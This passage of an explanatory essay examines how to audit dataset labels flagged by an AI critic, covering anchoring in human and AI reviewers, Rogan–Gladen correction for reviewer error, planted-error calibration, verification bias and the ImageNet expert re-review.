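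| The item, with the original and proposed labels among the options | The Mechanical Turk audit by Northcutt and colleagues |
| Only the item, taken from a pool of disputed ones | The two experts in the Nahum study; most of the MedCalc-Bench recomputation |
| Only the item, which the critic may or may not have flagged | Possibly OpenAI's second ratings without critiques |

The MedCalc-Bench audit includes both open and blind review. Ye and colleagues first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, check each of the 1,047 test labels five times. They gave it the patient's notes, the original score and a record of how GPT-4 and the scripts had produced that score. They flagged the 279 labels (26.6 percent) in which at least four runs found a clinically meaningful error. One of the physician authors then chose seven flagged cases from his own specialty, read the critiques and agreed with all seven.

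For the blind review, the same model first recomputed the scores without seeing the original labels. Three physicians then scored the 50 contested items, usually from the notes and the question alone. Their scores matched the original label in 10 cases and the recomputed label in 37, so at least three matched neither. The matching rule was fairly generous, usually allowing whole-number scores to differ by one point.

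Seven cases are too few to show that the critiques raised agreement from 80 percent, the share of blind scores that contradicted the original label, to 100 percent. If the physician agreed with flags 80 percent of the time in the long run, he would still agree with seven in a row about one time in five (0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21). The cases also differed, because he picked the seven himself while the 50 came from the largest disagreements. The spot check shows that the flags weren't obviously unreasonable, which is all Ye and colleagues needed to decide whether to continue.

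The 40 blind mismatches are much better evidence. The physicians presumably knew that their items were disputed, since they co-wrote the audit, which could have made them suspicious of the original labels. But they couldn't have worked out which number to write down from suspicion alone. Asking reviewers to recompute a score therefore protects against bias better than asking them whether the label is wrong, because a suspicious reviewer can answer yes to that question without checking.

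Auditors can also hide the original labels from the critic. Gemini flagged 26.6 percent of the labels when it could see them and disputed 27.3 percent when it recomputed the scores without them. Ye and colleagues take the similar rates as a sign that the result doesn't depend much on the setup. However, the 27.3 percent counts 160 items as undisputed only because the repeated blind runs didn't agree on an answer. Among the 887 items with a stable answer, the blind runs disputed 286 labels, or 32 percent. Both checks also used the same model, so the same misreading of the scoring rules could affect both.

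### How a visible answer pulls judgments toward it

People tend to give answers close to one they have just seen, even when it carries no information. Psychologists call this anchoring. In one experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of people and then asked what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. The answers were around 25 percent when the wheel had stopped at 10, and around 45 percent when it had stopped at 65.

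A similar pull affects people who label data. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment with 410 crowdworkers. In the main part, the workers labeled 200 excerpts from conversations about vaccination in New York, choosing from 20 themes such as "family and friends" or "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labeled each excerpt. Some worked unaided, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4.

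The table shows how many of GPT-4's suggested themes the workers also chose. The ranges cover three ways of presenting the suggestions.

| Workers who had to choose the theme | Suggestions hidden | Suggestions shown |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

In one version, the workers were told that the suggestions came from an AI, and in another they weren't, but the suggestions raised the overlap to more than 80 percent in both under the three-vote rule. So hiding the source of a verdict is a poor substitute for hiding the verdict. The workers who saw suggestions also spent longer on each excerpt than the unaided workers, partly because they had to rate the suggestions.

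If reviewers have seen a critic's verdicts, their rulings can make the critic look better than it is. Schroeder and colleagues scored GPT-4 against workers' majority labels using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the labels of unaided workers and 0.79 against the labels of workers who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same. The suggestions also changed how often a theme seemed to appear in the data. Unaided workers identified 4 excerpts in which people based vaccine decisions on data, while workers with suggestions identified 19.

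This is clear evidence that suggestions change labels, but not that they make the labels worse. The themes were subjective, and GPT-4 may have reminded workers of some they had overlooked. As with the CriticGPT result, without suggestions known to be wrong, we can't tell whether the suggestions showed people something they had missed or just persuaded them.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) ran that test on AI judges, which some audits use as reviewers. They used 441 commercial messages that people had sorted into three classes, such as compliant and prohibited. An older classifier had labeled 222 of them wrongly and 219 correctly. GPT-4.1 judged each message twice, once without a note and once with a note giving an attempt number and an earlier label that was always wrong.

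For the messages that the classifier had mislabeled, the note contained the classifier's wrong label. GPT-4.1 corrected 48 of these 222 labels when it saw only the message, but 25 when it also saw the note. For the other messages, the note contained a randomly chosen wrong label. GPT-4.1 had judged 167 of these messages correctly without the note, and it switched to the note's label on 17 of them (10 percent). Telling the model only that the message was a revision didn't reduce corrections, so the wrong label probably caused the drop, although Kapetanovic and colleagues caution that the attempt number may have contributed.

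Reviewers who see the original label are likely to miss real errors, and reviewers who see the critic's verdict are likely to confirm errors that don't exist. Showing both won't necessarily cancel these biases, because the critic's verdict usually comes with an argument and the original label comes with no explanation.

Hiding the earlier judgment is safer than warning a judge to ignore it, because the warning only partly worked. With the warning, the random wrong labels no longer reduced GPT-4.1's average accuracy, although 7 of 163 correct judgments still switched to the label in the note. When the note showed the classifier's own mistakes, GPT-4.1 still made fewer corrections, 50 instead of 66. In a separate test, GPT-4.1 scored a summary from 0 to 5. Seeing a low earlier score reduced its rating by 0.43 points without the warning and 0.46 with it. Asking the model to reason step by step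 increased the drop to 0.63 points.

Anchoring also varied with the task. Across eight models and 20 short texts, a low earlier score reduced ratings by an average of 0.34 points for factual answers but only 0.05 for code reviews. Perhaps the models had more to check in code, though there were only five texts of each kind. The tested models are no longer the strongest available, and we can't infer from these results or those from the crowdworkers how strongly a detailed critique would anchor an expert.

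### What blind reviewers miss

The best reason to show the critique is that some faults are very hard to find without one. When McAleese and colleagues inserted bugs into code, contractors working without help caught substantially fewer of them than CriticGPT did. The contractors wrote shorter reviews and sometimes didn't know the programming library involved. Their reviews were much more thorough when they started from CriticGPT's comments.

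Blind review can therefore make a good critic look bad. Suppose all 100 of a critic's flags are correct, but the faults are so subtle that an unaided reviewer finds only 40 of them. The blind confirmation rate will be 40 percent, although p is 100 percent. Blind review is also most likely to miss the most useful flags, which are the ones for faults that reviewers wouldn't notice on their own.

A blind reviewer may also mark an answer down for a different fault than the critic found. The reviewer has to read the critic's reason at some point to judge it.

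Blind recomputation can make the opposite error and count a defensible label as wrong. In the medical audit, some notes described several visits, and it was unclear which one the score should cover. Scoring rules also change. Older American guidance multiplied a methadone dose above 60 milligrams a day by 12 to get the equivalent morphine dose, while current guidance multiplies it by 4.7. A dose of 70 milligrams therefore converts to 840 milligrams of morphine under the older rule and 329 under the current one. A physician who saw the original label and its derivation might recognize the older rule and call the label outdated or ambiguous, but a blind physician would only produce a different number.

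Seeing a critique doesn't always help, though. McAleese and colleagues gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, one that passed the tests and one that failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the right one and couldn't run the code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly improve their choices, because the critic usually couldn't find the bugs either. This experiment used an early critic, but unlike the audit of "flawless" answers, it had a known outcome against which to check the reviewers.

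### Recording a judgment before and after the reveal

Reviewers can both work blind and use the critique by ruling on each item twice. They record the first ruling after seeing only the item, then read the critique and record a second ruling without changing the first.

For 100 flagged answers, the two rulings might be as follows, again with invented numbers:

| | Fault after the reveal | No fault after the reveal |
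|---|---|---|
| Fault before the reveal | 11 | 1 |
| No fault before the reveal | 13 | 75 |

The confirmation rate is 12 percent before the reveal and 24 percent after it, as in the two-by-two experiment. But the auditor now knows which 13 answers the reviewers marked down only after reading the critique, and can have someone else check those critiques by running the code or looking up the source. Checking 13 claims takes far less work than reviewing all 100 answers again.

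Planting false critiques on sound answers can help show how many of these 13 rulings came from persuasion. Suppose reviewers who saw no fault at first accept 5 percent of the false critiques. If the planted critiques are as convincing as the real ones, persuasion should account for at most about four of the 13 (5 percent of 88), and most of the 13 would be real faults that the reviewers had missed.

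The second question should be whether the answer is wrong, and what in the answer or an outside source shows it. In their follow-up, Cecil and Freedman told some medical experts to assume that the comments were correct, which defeats the purpose of a second judgment.

Some teams already collect independent judgments before consulting a model. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo relabeled short texts in 11 languages according to what they suggest about the speaker, such as whether the speaker is an adult or a vegetarian. To reduce anchoring, annotators labeled the texts before anyone considered the model's answers. A senior expert then reviewed selected cases where the model and the annotator disagreed, and kept the annotator's label unless there was clear evidence against it.

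The sampling also provided some blinding. The model had disagreed with the old labels on about two-thirds of the texts and agreed on the rest, so a text's inclusion in the sample didn't prove that its label was disputed. Still, the annotators weren't fully independent of AI, because experts had used a language model to help find patterns for the labeling guidelines. Gao and colleagues describe a working practice rather than an experiment, so we don't know how much anchoring it prevented.

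Having reviewers judge blind before they see the critique can cause two problems. Reviewers who have already ruled "no fault" may defend that ruling against a valid critique, much as annotators in the VariErr study stood by many reasons that their peers rejected. Others may rush the blind judgment because they know a critique is coming. An auditor can check for both problems by randomly assigning some reviewers to see the critique from the start and others to receive no critique. If reviewers who judge twice confirm many fewer flags than those who saw the critique immediately, their first ruling is probably making them reluctant to confirm. If their blind rulings find fewer faults than those of reviewers who never expect a critique, they are probably rushing.

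## How much of a confirmation rate is reviewer error?

Reviewers' false confirmations raise the confirmation rate, and the real errors they miss lower it. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they count infections with an imperfect test. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) showed that the share of positive tests is a bad estimate of how common a disease is, and gave a formula for correcting it. The same formula works for flags if you know how often the reviewers err.

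### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Reviewers uphold flags on wrong labels, a share p of those flagged, with probability Se, and on right labels, a share 1 − p, with probability 1 − Sp. The confirmation rate is therefore

c = p·Se + (1 − p)(1 − Sp)

Collecting the terms in p gives c = p(Se + Sp − 1) + (1 − Sp), so

p = (c + Sp − 1) / (Se + Sp − 1)

We can apply this to the 24 percent of flags that OpenAI's reviewers upheld when they saw critiques of "flawless" answers. McAleese and colleagues don't report Se or Sp for those reviewers, so in the table we assume that Se is 80 percent and try three values of Sp.

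| Assumed Sp | True error share p | Flags correctly upheld, per 1,000 | Flags wrongly upheld, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 94% | 24% | 195 | 45 |
| 85% | 14% | 111 | 129 |
| 76% | 0% | 0 | 240 |

At an Sp of 85 percent, more than half of the confirmations are false. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by about six to one in that row, so even a modest rate of reviewer error on them produces many false confirmations.

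In the first row, the 45 false confirmations nearly offset the 49 missed errors. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a similar cancellation for an AI judge that checked whether recommended items existed in a catalog. The judge's 8 false positives and 16 false negatives changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

For given values of Se and Sp, the errors cancel at only one value of p. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that the uncorrected rate is too high when p is below that value and too low when p is above it. With Se at 80 percent and Sp at 85 percent, the errors cancel when p is about 43 percent. Reviewer error can therefore make a good critic look worse than it is. For example, experts upheld 83 percent of the critic's flags on BIRD Mini-Dev. If their Se was 90 percent and their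 Sp 85 percent, about 91 percent of the flags were correct.

### When the formula breaks down

If Se + Sp = 1, the denominator is zero. Reviewers then uphold flags equally often on right and wrong labels, so c is the same whatever p is. When the sum is slightly above 1, a small mistake in Se or Sp can greatly change the estimate of p.

The formula can also give impossible results. If c is 24 percent, Se 80 percent and Sp 70 percent, then p is −12 percent. Such reviewers would uphold 30 percent of flags even if every flagged label were right, so a rate of 24 percent doesn't fit them unless chance made c unusually low. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, recommend leaving such combinations out of the analysis.

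If reviewers do better than chance, the confirmation rate c must lie between 1 − Sp and Se. A rate of 24 percent therefore implies, apart from sampling error, that Sp is at least 76 percent. This bound requires no gold labels, but it still allows p to be zero.

Impossible results also occur in practice when Sp is estimated from too few items. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge's specificity on the film dataset MovieLens depended on only three labeled items that were missing from the catalog. Three of the four corrected rates for that dataset were negative.

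### Uncertainty in Se and Sp

Edwards and colleagues apply the correction to an HIV survey in East Africa. Of 225 pregnant participants who took a rapid test, 12 (5.3 percent) tested positive. In a separate validation study, the test was positive for 208 of 221 infected people and negative for 31 of 32 uninfected people. The corrected prevalence estimate is 2.4 percent, with a standard error of 3.7 points, so the true prevalence could plausibly be between zero and nearly 10 percent.

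Most of that uncertainty comes from the results for the 32 uninfected people. If all 32 had tested negative, the corrected estimate would be 5.7 percent. If only 30 had tested negative, the estimate would be below zero.

The variance formula shows where the uncertainty comes from:

Var(p) ≈ [c(1 − c)/n + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/r] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of flags reviewed, m is the number of wrong labels used to measure Se, and r is the number of right labels used to measure Sp. For 1,000 flags with c at 24 percent, Se at 80 percent and Sp at 85 percent, the estimate of p is 14 percent. The approximate 95 percent interval depends heavily on how precisely we know Se and Sp.

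| Basis for Se and Sp | Interval for p |
|---|---|
| Both known exactly | 10–18% |
| 50 wrong and 50 right labels | 0–28% |
| 50 wrong and 500 right labels | 8–20% |

An auditor who measures Se and Sp on 50 labels each and then treats them as exact would report the first interval when the second is correct. Ruling on more flags would hardly help, because even with an unlimited number, the second interval would extend about 13 points on either side of the estimate. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) make the same point about AI judges in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*. An AI judge can easily produce more verdicts, but they can't remove the uncertainty about the judge's own error rates.

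The formula is also unreliable in small samples. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's interval performs poorly, and several common alternatives treat Se and Sp as known. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted interval that allows for uncertainty in both. In one of their examples, about 200 human-labeled items were enough for an interval narrower than 10 points. That example is favorable because the corrected rate is zero and the method cuts the interval off at zero.

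### When only ranges are known

Often the most an auditor can defend is a statement such as "our reviewers catch at least 70 percent of real errors and reject at least 90 percent of false claims." Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026), in *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, derive what follows from such statements. If Se is at least a and Sp is at least b, then

(c + b − 1)/b ≤ p ≤ c/a

with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1. The lower end is the case where reviewers catch every real error but make as many false confirmations as b allows. The upper end is the case where they make no false confirmations but miss as many errors as a allows.

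For c = 24 percent, a = 70 percent and b = 90 percent, p lies between 16 and 34 percent. If the auditor can also justify upper limits of 90 percent for Se and 95 percent for Sp, the range narrows to about 18 to 29 percent. For yes-or-no rulings, narrowing these ranges further requires more information, and the calculation gives no reason to favor the middle of a range over its ends.

The auditor's conclusion depends on which quantity they put a range on. Stoye (2020), in *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests*, criticizes an earlier COVID-19 analysis that assumed 60 to 90 percent of negative test results were correct. Under that assumption, between 10 and 40 percent of the people tested must be infected even if every test comes back negative. An auditor who assumes that 60 to 90 percent of rejected flags deserved rejection makes the same mistake. Even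 if the reviewers rejected every flag, the auditor would conclude that at least a tenth of the flagged labels were wrong. A range for Se or Sp doesn't force a minimum error rate in this way.

Ranges can also come from data. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) uses a small human-labeled sample to set limits on an AI judge's error rates, then finds the most likely true rate within those limits. The method works less well when the sample contains very few right items or very few wrong ones.

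### Planted errors

The most direct way to measure reviewers' sensitivity (Se) is to plant known errors among the ordinary flags they review. If they uphold 40 of 50 planted errors, their Se on those items is about 80 percent.

McAleese and colleagues planted errors on a large scale, mainly to train and compare critics. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then explained each bug in writing as if they had caught it in code review. They also ran an AI critic on the altered code, and if it found the bug in all three attempts, they were supposed to try a trickier one. OpenAI didn't enforce this rule strictly, but the rule made the bugs noticeably harder to find, even for the researchers.

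The team also checked whether the editing left obvious traces by training classifiers to tell altered code from other code, and the small classifiers did poorly. An audit needs a similar check, because reviewers who can recognize a planted item will look harder at it than at the others.

The auditor can measure Sp with the same kind of refuted claims used in the test for persuasion. Planted errors don't measure it, because code without a planted bug may still contain a natural one, and a reviewer who upholds a flag against that code may be right.

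Planted bugs also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that bugs raters had caught during ordinary ChatGPT training were less severe on average and easier to find than planted bugs, which suggests that estimates of Se from planted bugs would be too low. But a critic auditing approved answers is looking for bugs that the rater missed, and these may be just as hard to find as the planted ones or harder.

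The inserted bugs also differed from natural ones in their mix of types. One version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Reviewers could similarly be better at recognizing the types that contractors tend to plant. Suppose Se is 80 percent on planted errors but 60 percent on natural ones, and Sp is 94 percent. A confirmation rate of 24 percent then implies that p is 33 percent, rather than the 24 percent calculated using Se from planted errors. The team suggests training models to insert bugs that look more like a model's usual mistakes.

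### Why a reference description improves agreement

Contractors who rated critiques of altered code saw a description of the bug written when it was inserted. They agreed much more often on whether a critique mentioned that bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained invented problems. They also agreed more on which of two critiques was better when they had a reference bug than when the critiques were of ordinary low-rated code.

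This makes sense, because a contractor who has the description only needs to compare the critique with one known bug, instead of finding every fault in the program or working out whether an obscure claim is true. McAleese and colleagues gave this as a reason for planting bugs, since contractors may struggle to check unfamiliar claims or notice serious problems that a critique leaves out.

Those ratings are unsuitable for measuring Se because the raters had a reference description, which reviewers in a real audit don't have. The auditor therefore has to hide the description from reviewers while they rule on planted errors, but can use it afterward to check whether a reviewer upheld the flag because of the planted bug or something else.

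### Other ways to measure reviewers

Flags already settled by running code, such as the true and false claims about the `/safedir` function, can supply both numbers. Reviewers can rule on these claims without seeing the test results. But claims that a quick test can settle may be clearer than the rest. When McAleese and colleagues asked contractors to pick the programming solution that passed its tests, their accuracy fell sharply as the problems became harder. Reviewers' results on easy programs are therefore weak evidence of how they would do on difficult ones.

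Another option is to test reviewers on items so easy that every expert agrees on them. The experts can't be the reviewers being tested, who would otherwise get a perfect score by definition. Even with separate groups, reviewers will probably do better on easy items than on typical flags, so their scores give rough upper limits on Se and Sp. The range formula needs lower limits, and upper limits alone usually leave p anywhere between 0 and 100 percent.

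Repeated review has a similar weakness, because it misses any mistake a reviewer makes both times. If reviewers reverse themselves on 20 percent of flags when they see them a second time, at least 10 percent of their rulings are wrong, since one of any two contradictory rulings must be wrong. Latent class models can estimate Se and Sp from several reviewers' votes, but only by assuming how the reviewers' errors are related.

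### Do error rates carry over to new flags?

All of these methods measure reviewers on one set of items and apply the result to another. Lee and colleagues show that the two sets don't need the same share of errors. An auditor can plant errors in half of the trusted items even if only 14 percent of the real flags are correct, because Se is measured only on wrong labels and Sp only on right ones. But reviewers must spot wrong labels at the same rate in both sets, and must also clear right labels at the same rate in both.

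Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested whether this holds for AI judges. Mistral Large judged biology answers from two other models. Its Se + Sp − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect judge, was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but 0.09 on Gemma 3's, even though only the source of the answers had changed.

Correcting with borrowed error rates can be worse than not correcting at all. In Fiedler's case study, using one model's calibration for both models led to a confident conclusion that the better model was worse. In his simulations, the corrected comparison was sometimes more biased than the raw one. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore recommends correcting only where the trusted items cover the kind of material under review, and otherwise reporting a range. For a critic's flags, this means measuring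 reviewers' error rates separately for each kind of claim, such as factual errors and security bugs, wherever there are enough trusted items.

### The circularity objection

An obvious objection is that the audit needs reviewers because it has no gold labels, but measuring reviewer error requires items whose true status is already known. If other experts supply those items, their judgments could also be questioned.

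A proof by Chen and colleagues supports the objection. It shows that yes-or-no reports alone, however many, are compatible with every possible error share. If reviewers are equally likely to uphold flags on right and wrong labels, any value of p produces the same votes. Assuming that wrong labels attract at least as many votes to uphold as right ones doesn't help, because the two could still be equal. Without further assumptions, any method that always gives an interval and is right 95 percent of the time must return the whole range from 0 to 100 percent at least 90 percent of the time.

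Bounding p requires much less than gold labels for the whole dataset. If reviewers uphold flags on 40 of 50 planted errors and reject 92 of 100 refuted claims, the lower ends of the 95 percent intervals are about 67 percent for Se and 85 percent for Sp. With c at 24 percent, p then lies between roughly 11 and 36 percent, before allowing for chance in c. This range is wide, but it rules out both a useless critic and one that is usually right, as long as the reviewers do about as well on real flags as on these 150 trusted items.

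The trusted items can contain mistakes too. Lee and colleagues treat human judgments as the truth. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* answers the circularity objection by checking its AI judge against human labels, but its labeling form showed people the judge's verdict, so their labels were not fully independent of it.

A few wrong labels in the supposedly right set needn't ruin the estimate. Suppose reviewers uphold flags on 15 of 100 such labels, so Sp is 85 percent. If 5 of those 15 labels were in fact wrong, the reviewers made only 10 mistakes on 95 right labels, and Sp is about 89 percent. With c at 24 percent and Se at 80 percent, p rises from 14 to 19 percent. An auditor who suspects errors of this size can widen the range for Sp to include them. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) does this more formally for medical tests,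 deriving ranges for a test's accuracy and for disease prevalence when the reference test is imperfect.

A more practical objection is that anyone with access to trusted experts could skip the correction and have them rule on a random sample of the flags. Choi and colleagues compared these two uses of human labels for AI judges on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Measuring the judge's errors took fewer human labels than checking answers directly for only 6 of 56 pairs of models. With one judge that was right 84 percent of the time, it would have taken about four times as many labels as a direct check, because the judge was poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

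By the same calculation, checking flags directly is more precise in the example with Se at 80 percent and Sp at 85 percent. One hundred trusted rulings on randomly chosen flags would estimate p to within about 7 points, while using 100 trusted items to measure the ordinary reviewers would estimate it to within about 11 points at best. Measuring reviewers makes more sense when trusted items are easy to obtain, as planted errors and refuted claims can be, or when no expert is reliable enough to settle the real flags.

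## What do confirmed flags imply about the whole dataset?

Confirmed flags establish a minimum for the share of labels in the dataset that are wrong, but they put almost no upper limit on it. Even if reviewers judge every flag correctly, they haven't examined the unflagged labels, which are usually the large majority. To get a useful upper limit, they have to review some of those too.

### Bounds from the flagged labels alone

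The true error rate is e = f·p + (1 − f)·u. If nobody has reviewed an unflagged label, u could be anything from 0 to 1. Putting in these two extremes gives

f·p ≤ e ≤ f·p + 1 − f

In the dataset of 10,000 labels, the critic flagged 1,000 and reviewers upheld 500 of those flags. If the reviewers made no mistakes, the dataset's error rate e is between 5 and 95 percent. The gap between these bounds is always 1 − f, the fraction of labels the critic didn't flag, so better reviewers can't narrow it.

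The ceiling assumes that every unflagged label is wrong, which is implausible, but lowering it requires a further assumption or more data. One mild assumption is that the critic does no worse than chance, so unflagged labels are wrong no more often than flagged ones. Then neither u nor e can exceed p, which lowers the ceiling in this example from 95 to 50 percent.

A high confirmation rate doesn't imply a high lower bound, because the bound also depends on how much the critic flagged. The ten-dataset audit by Northcutt and colleagues includes datasets with a high confirmation rate but a low bound.

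| Dataset | Flag rate | Confirmation rate | Lower bound on the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 1.5% | 90% | 1.35% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs) | 22.4% | 26% | 5.85% |
| QuickDraw (doodles) | 13.5% | 75% | 10.1% |

Workers upheld nine in ten flags in AudioSet and only one in four in CIFAR-100, yet the lower bound on the error rate is more than four times as high for CIFAR-100. In QuickDraw, workers checked 2,500 of 6.8 million flags, and the team applied the confirmation rate from that sample to the rest to estimate about 5.1 million errors.

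These lower bounds use the confirmation rate c in place of p, so they hold only if the reviewers didn't confirm too many false claims. An auditor who isn't sure how accurate the reviewers are should use the lowest defensible value of p. For example, if reviewers catch at least 70 percent of real errors and reject at least 90 percent of false claims, and c is 50 percent, the range formula gives a p between 44 and 71 percent. The lower bound on e then falls from 5 to 4.4 percent, and the upper bound rises to 97 percent.

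OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4 percent of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty if those rulings are right. If a tenth of them were mistaken, the lower bound would be about 15 percent. OpenAI reported no review of the 362 tasks outside the audit, so the upper bound is 444 of 500, or 89 percent.

The benchmark's error rate is 16.4 percent only if all 362 remaining tasks are sound. OpenAI's model o3 had solved them consistently, so probably few have overly strict tests, but some may have lax ones. If only 5 percent of the 362 were faulty, the benchmark's error rate would be 20 percent. Applying the 59.4 percent rate to all 500 tasks would also be wrong, because OpenAI measured it on hard tasks.

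### Verification bias

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias. Doctors often give the definitive test, such as a biopsy, mainly to patients whose screening test looked abnormal, so they know much less about the rest. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate the problem in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* with 500 invented patients who have a scan for cancer. The table's last column applies each row's biopsy results to everyone in that row.

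| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Estimated cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |
| All | 500 | 115 | 55 | 117 |

Among patients who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, or 91 percent. But doctors biopsied only 40 of the 400 patients with normal scans. They found 5 cancers, which suggests about 50 among all 400. Correcting for unbiopsied patients in both the normal and abnormal scan groups gives an estimate of about 67 cancers caught out of 117, or 57 percent. This correction comes from Colin Begg and Robert Greenes.

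For a critic, the scan corresponds to the flag and the biopsy to the reviewer's ruling. The same arithmetic gives the overall rate of cancer:

0.2 × 0.667 + 0.8 × 0.125 ≈ 0.23

This is the formula for e, with one patient in five "flagged". Treating everyone without a biopsy as healthy would give 55 of 500, or 11 percent, less than half the corrected figure. Treating unflagged labels as correct is the same mistake, so an audit that does this gives only a lower bound. If doctors had biopsied nobody with a normal scan, they would have found no missed cancers, and the scan would seem to have caught them all. Similarly, a critic will seem to have caught every labeling error if nobody reviews the labels it didn't flag.

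Verification bias doesn't necessarily distort the confirmation rate. As de Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, the share of positive results that are correct stays unbiased if the decision to verify a case depends only on the test result. An auditor who reviews a random sample of flags can therefore estimate c for all flags without bias. The bias affects what people infer about the whole dataset and about how many errors the critic catches.

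The Begg–Greenes correction relies on the same condition. If doctors had biopsied the patients with normal scans who also had worrying symptoms, the 5 cancers in 40 would overstate the rate among the other patients with normal scans. An auditor who reviews only the unflagged labels that seem odd will overestimate u in the same way. De Groot and colleagues point out that the data at hand can't show whether the condition holds. Choosing the unflagged labels at random satisfies it by design.

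Sometimes doctors can't verify a negative result. De Groot and colleagues describe scans for the spread of esophageal cancer, where doctors can take a biopsy of a spot that lights up but wouldn't know where to put the needle if nothing does. Reviewers of long chatbot answers have a milder version of this problem. They can check a flagged error by going to the flagged passage, but they have to check the whole answer to confirm that an unflagged one has no errors.

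*Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* reports that Greenes and Begg examined 145 medical studies from 1976 to 1980 and found that 26 percent had verification bias the investigators had not recognized.

### The expert review of ImageNet

Northcutt and colleagues also reviewed unflagged images, which most audits leave out. They randomly drew one unflagged image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes and one flagged image from each of the 934 classes where the critic had flagged any, for a total of 1,934 images.

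The reviewers were the three authors and an experienced data labeler. They didn't know which images the critic had flagged, and the order of the two images and of the two suggested labels was random. At least two of them judged each image, looking up unfamiliar classes online. They agreed on 77 percent of the images and settled the other 438 by discussion. They averaged 67 seconds per image, compared with 5 seconds for the Mechanical Turk workers.

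They found errors in 386 of the flagged images (41.4 percent by the published figure) and in 160 of the unflagged ones (16.0 percent). A flagged image was 2.6 times as likely to be mislabeled as an unflagged one, so the critic was clearly useful. But 89 percent of ImageNet's validation images were unflagged, and 16 percent of those is about 7,100 errors, far more than the 2,916 that the workers had confirmed among the flags. Northcutt and colleagues counted the errors in both groups and raised their estimate of ImageNet's error rate from 6 percent to about 20 percent.

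That sum combines the workers' rulings on flagged images with the experts' rulings on unflagged ones. De Groot and colleagues call this differential verification and warn against it because the two checks may apply different standards. In one study they discuss, doctors X-rayed patients whose elbow test suggested a fracture. They telephoned most of the others about a week later, but some of the others had an X-ray anyway. A correction based on the X-rays from this second group showed that a reassuring test result was less reliable than the study had reported, and below the 97 percent the doctors wanted.

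In ImageNet the mixture makes little difference. Using the experts' rate for both groups gives

0.109 × 0.413 + 0.891 × 0.160 ≈ 0.188

or about 19 percent. On these figures, the critic had flagged only about a quarter of the mislabeled images.

#### Counting only agreed corrections

The definition of an error matters far more. Of the 160 unflagged "errors", 91 fit both the original class and the critic's preferred alternative, and 37 fit neither. The experts replaced the original label with the critic's alternative in only the other 32, or 3.2 percent of the unflagged sample. The next table applies the experts' rates to all 50,000 images under three definitions.

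| What counts as an error | Flagged sample | Unflagged sample | Implied rate for ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the critic's class fits | 17.7% | 3.2% | 4.8% |
| Also count images where neither class fits | 28.3% | 6.9% | 9.2% |
| Also count images where both classes fit | 41.3% | 16.0% | 18.8% |

If we use the workers' 1,428 corrections for the flagged images instead of the experts' rate, the first row comes to 5.7 percent. Agreed corrections are therefore roughly 5 to 6 percent. This is close to the original headline figure of 6 percent only by coincidence, because that figure covers every kind of error but only among flagged images, while this one covers a single kind of error across the whole set.

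The 20 percent estimate is reasonable for how many ImageNet images lack a single indisputable label. It would be misleading to say that a fifth of the labels are wrong in the way that labeling a leopard as a cheetah is wrong. The first row is probably a little low as a count of such errors, because some images where neither class fits have a correct ImageNet class that the form didn't offer.

#### One flagged image per class

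Drawing one flagged image from every class underrepresents heavily flagged classes, because a class with twenty flags gets the same weight as a class with one. This seems to have affected the sample somewhat. Under the main audit's rule, the workers had upheld 53.6 percent of all 5,440 flags but only 48.5 percent of the flags in this sample (453 of 934).

The experts' 41 percent is therefore probably too low for flags in general. Raising it in the same proportion would add only about half a percentage point to the estimate for the whole dataset, because flagged images are a small part of it. The unflagged sample is less affected because every class has 50 validation images, most of them unflagged. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing flags at random from the full list or by weighting each class's result by its number of flags.

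Northcutt and colleagues report nearly equal error rates for workers and experts on the flagged sample, 42.2 and 41.4 percent. But the workers' rate leaves out 103 images on which they reached no majority, and the main audit counts those as errors. Counting them as errors puts the workers' rate about 7 percentage points above the experts'.

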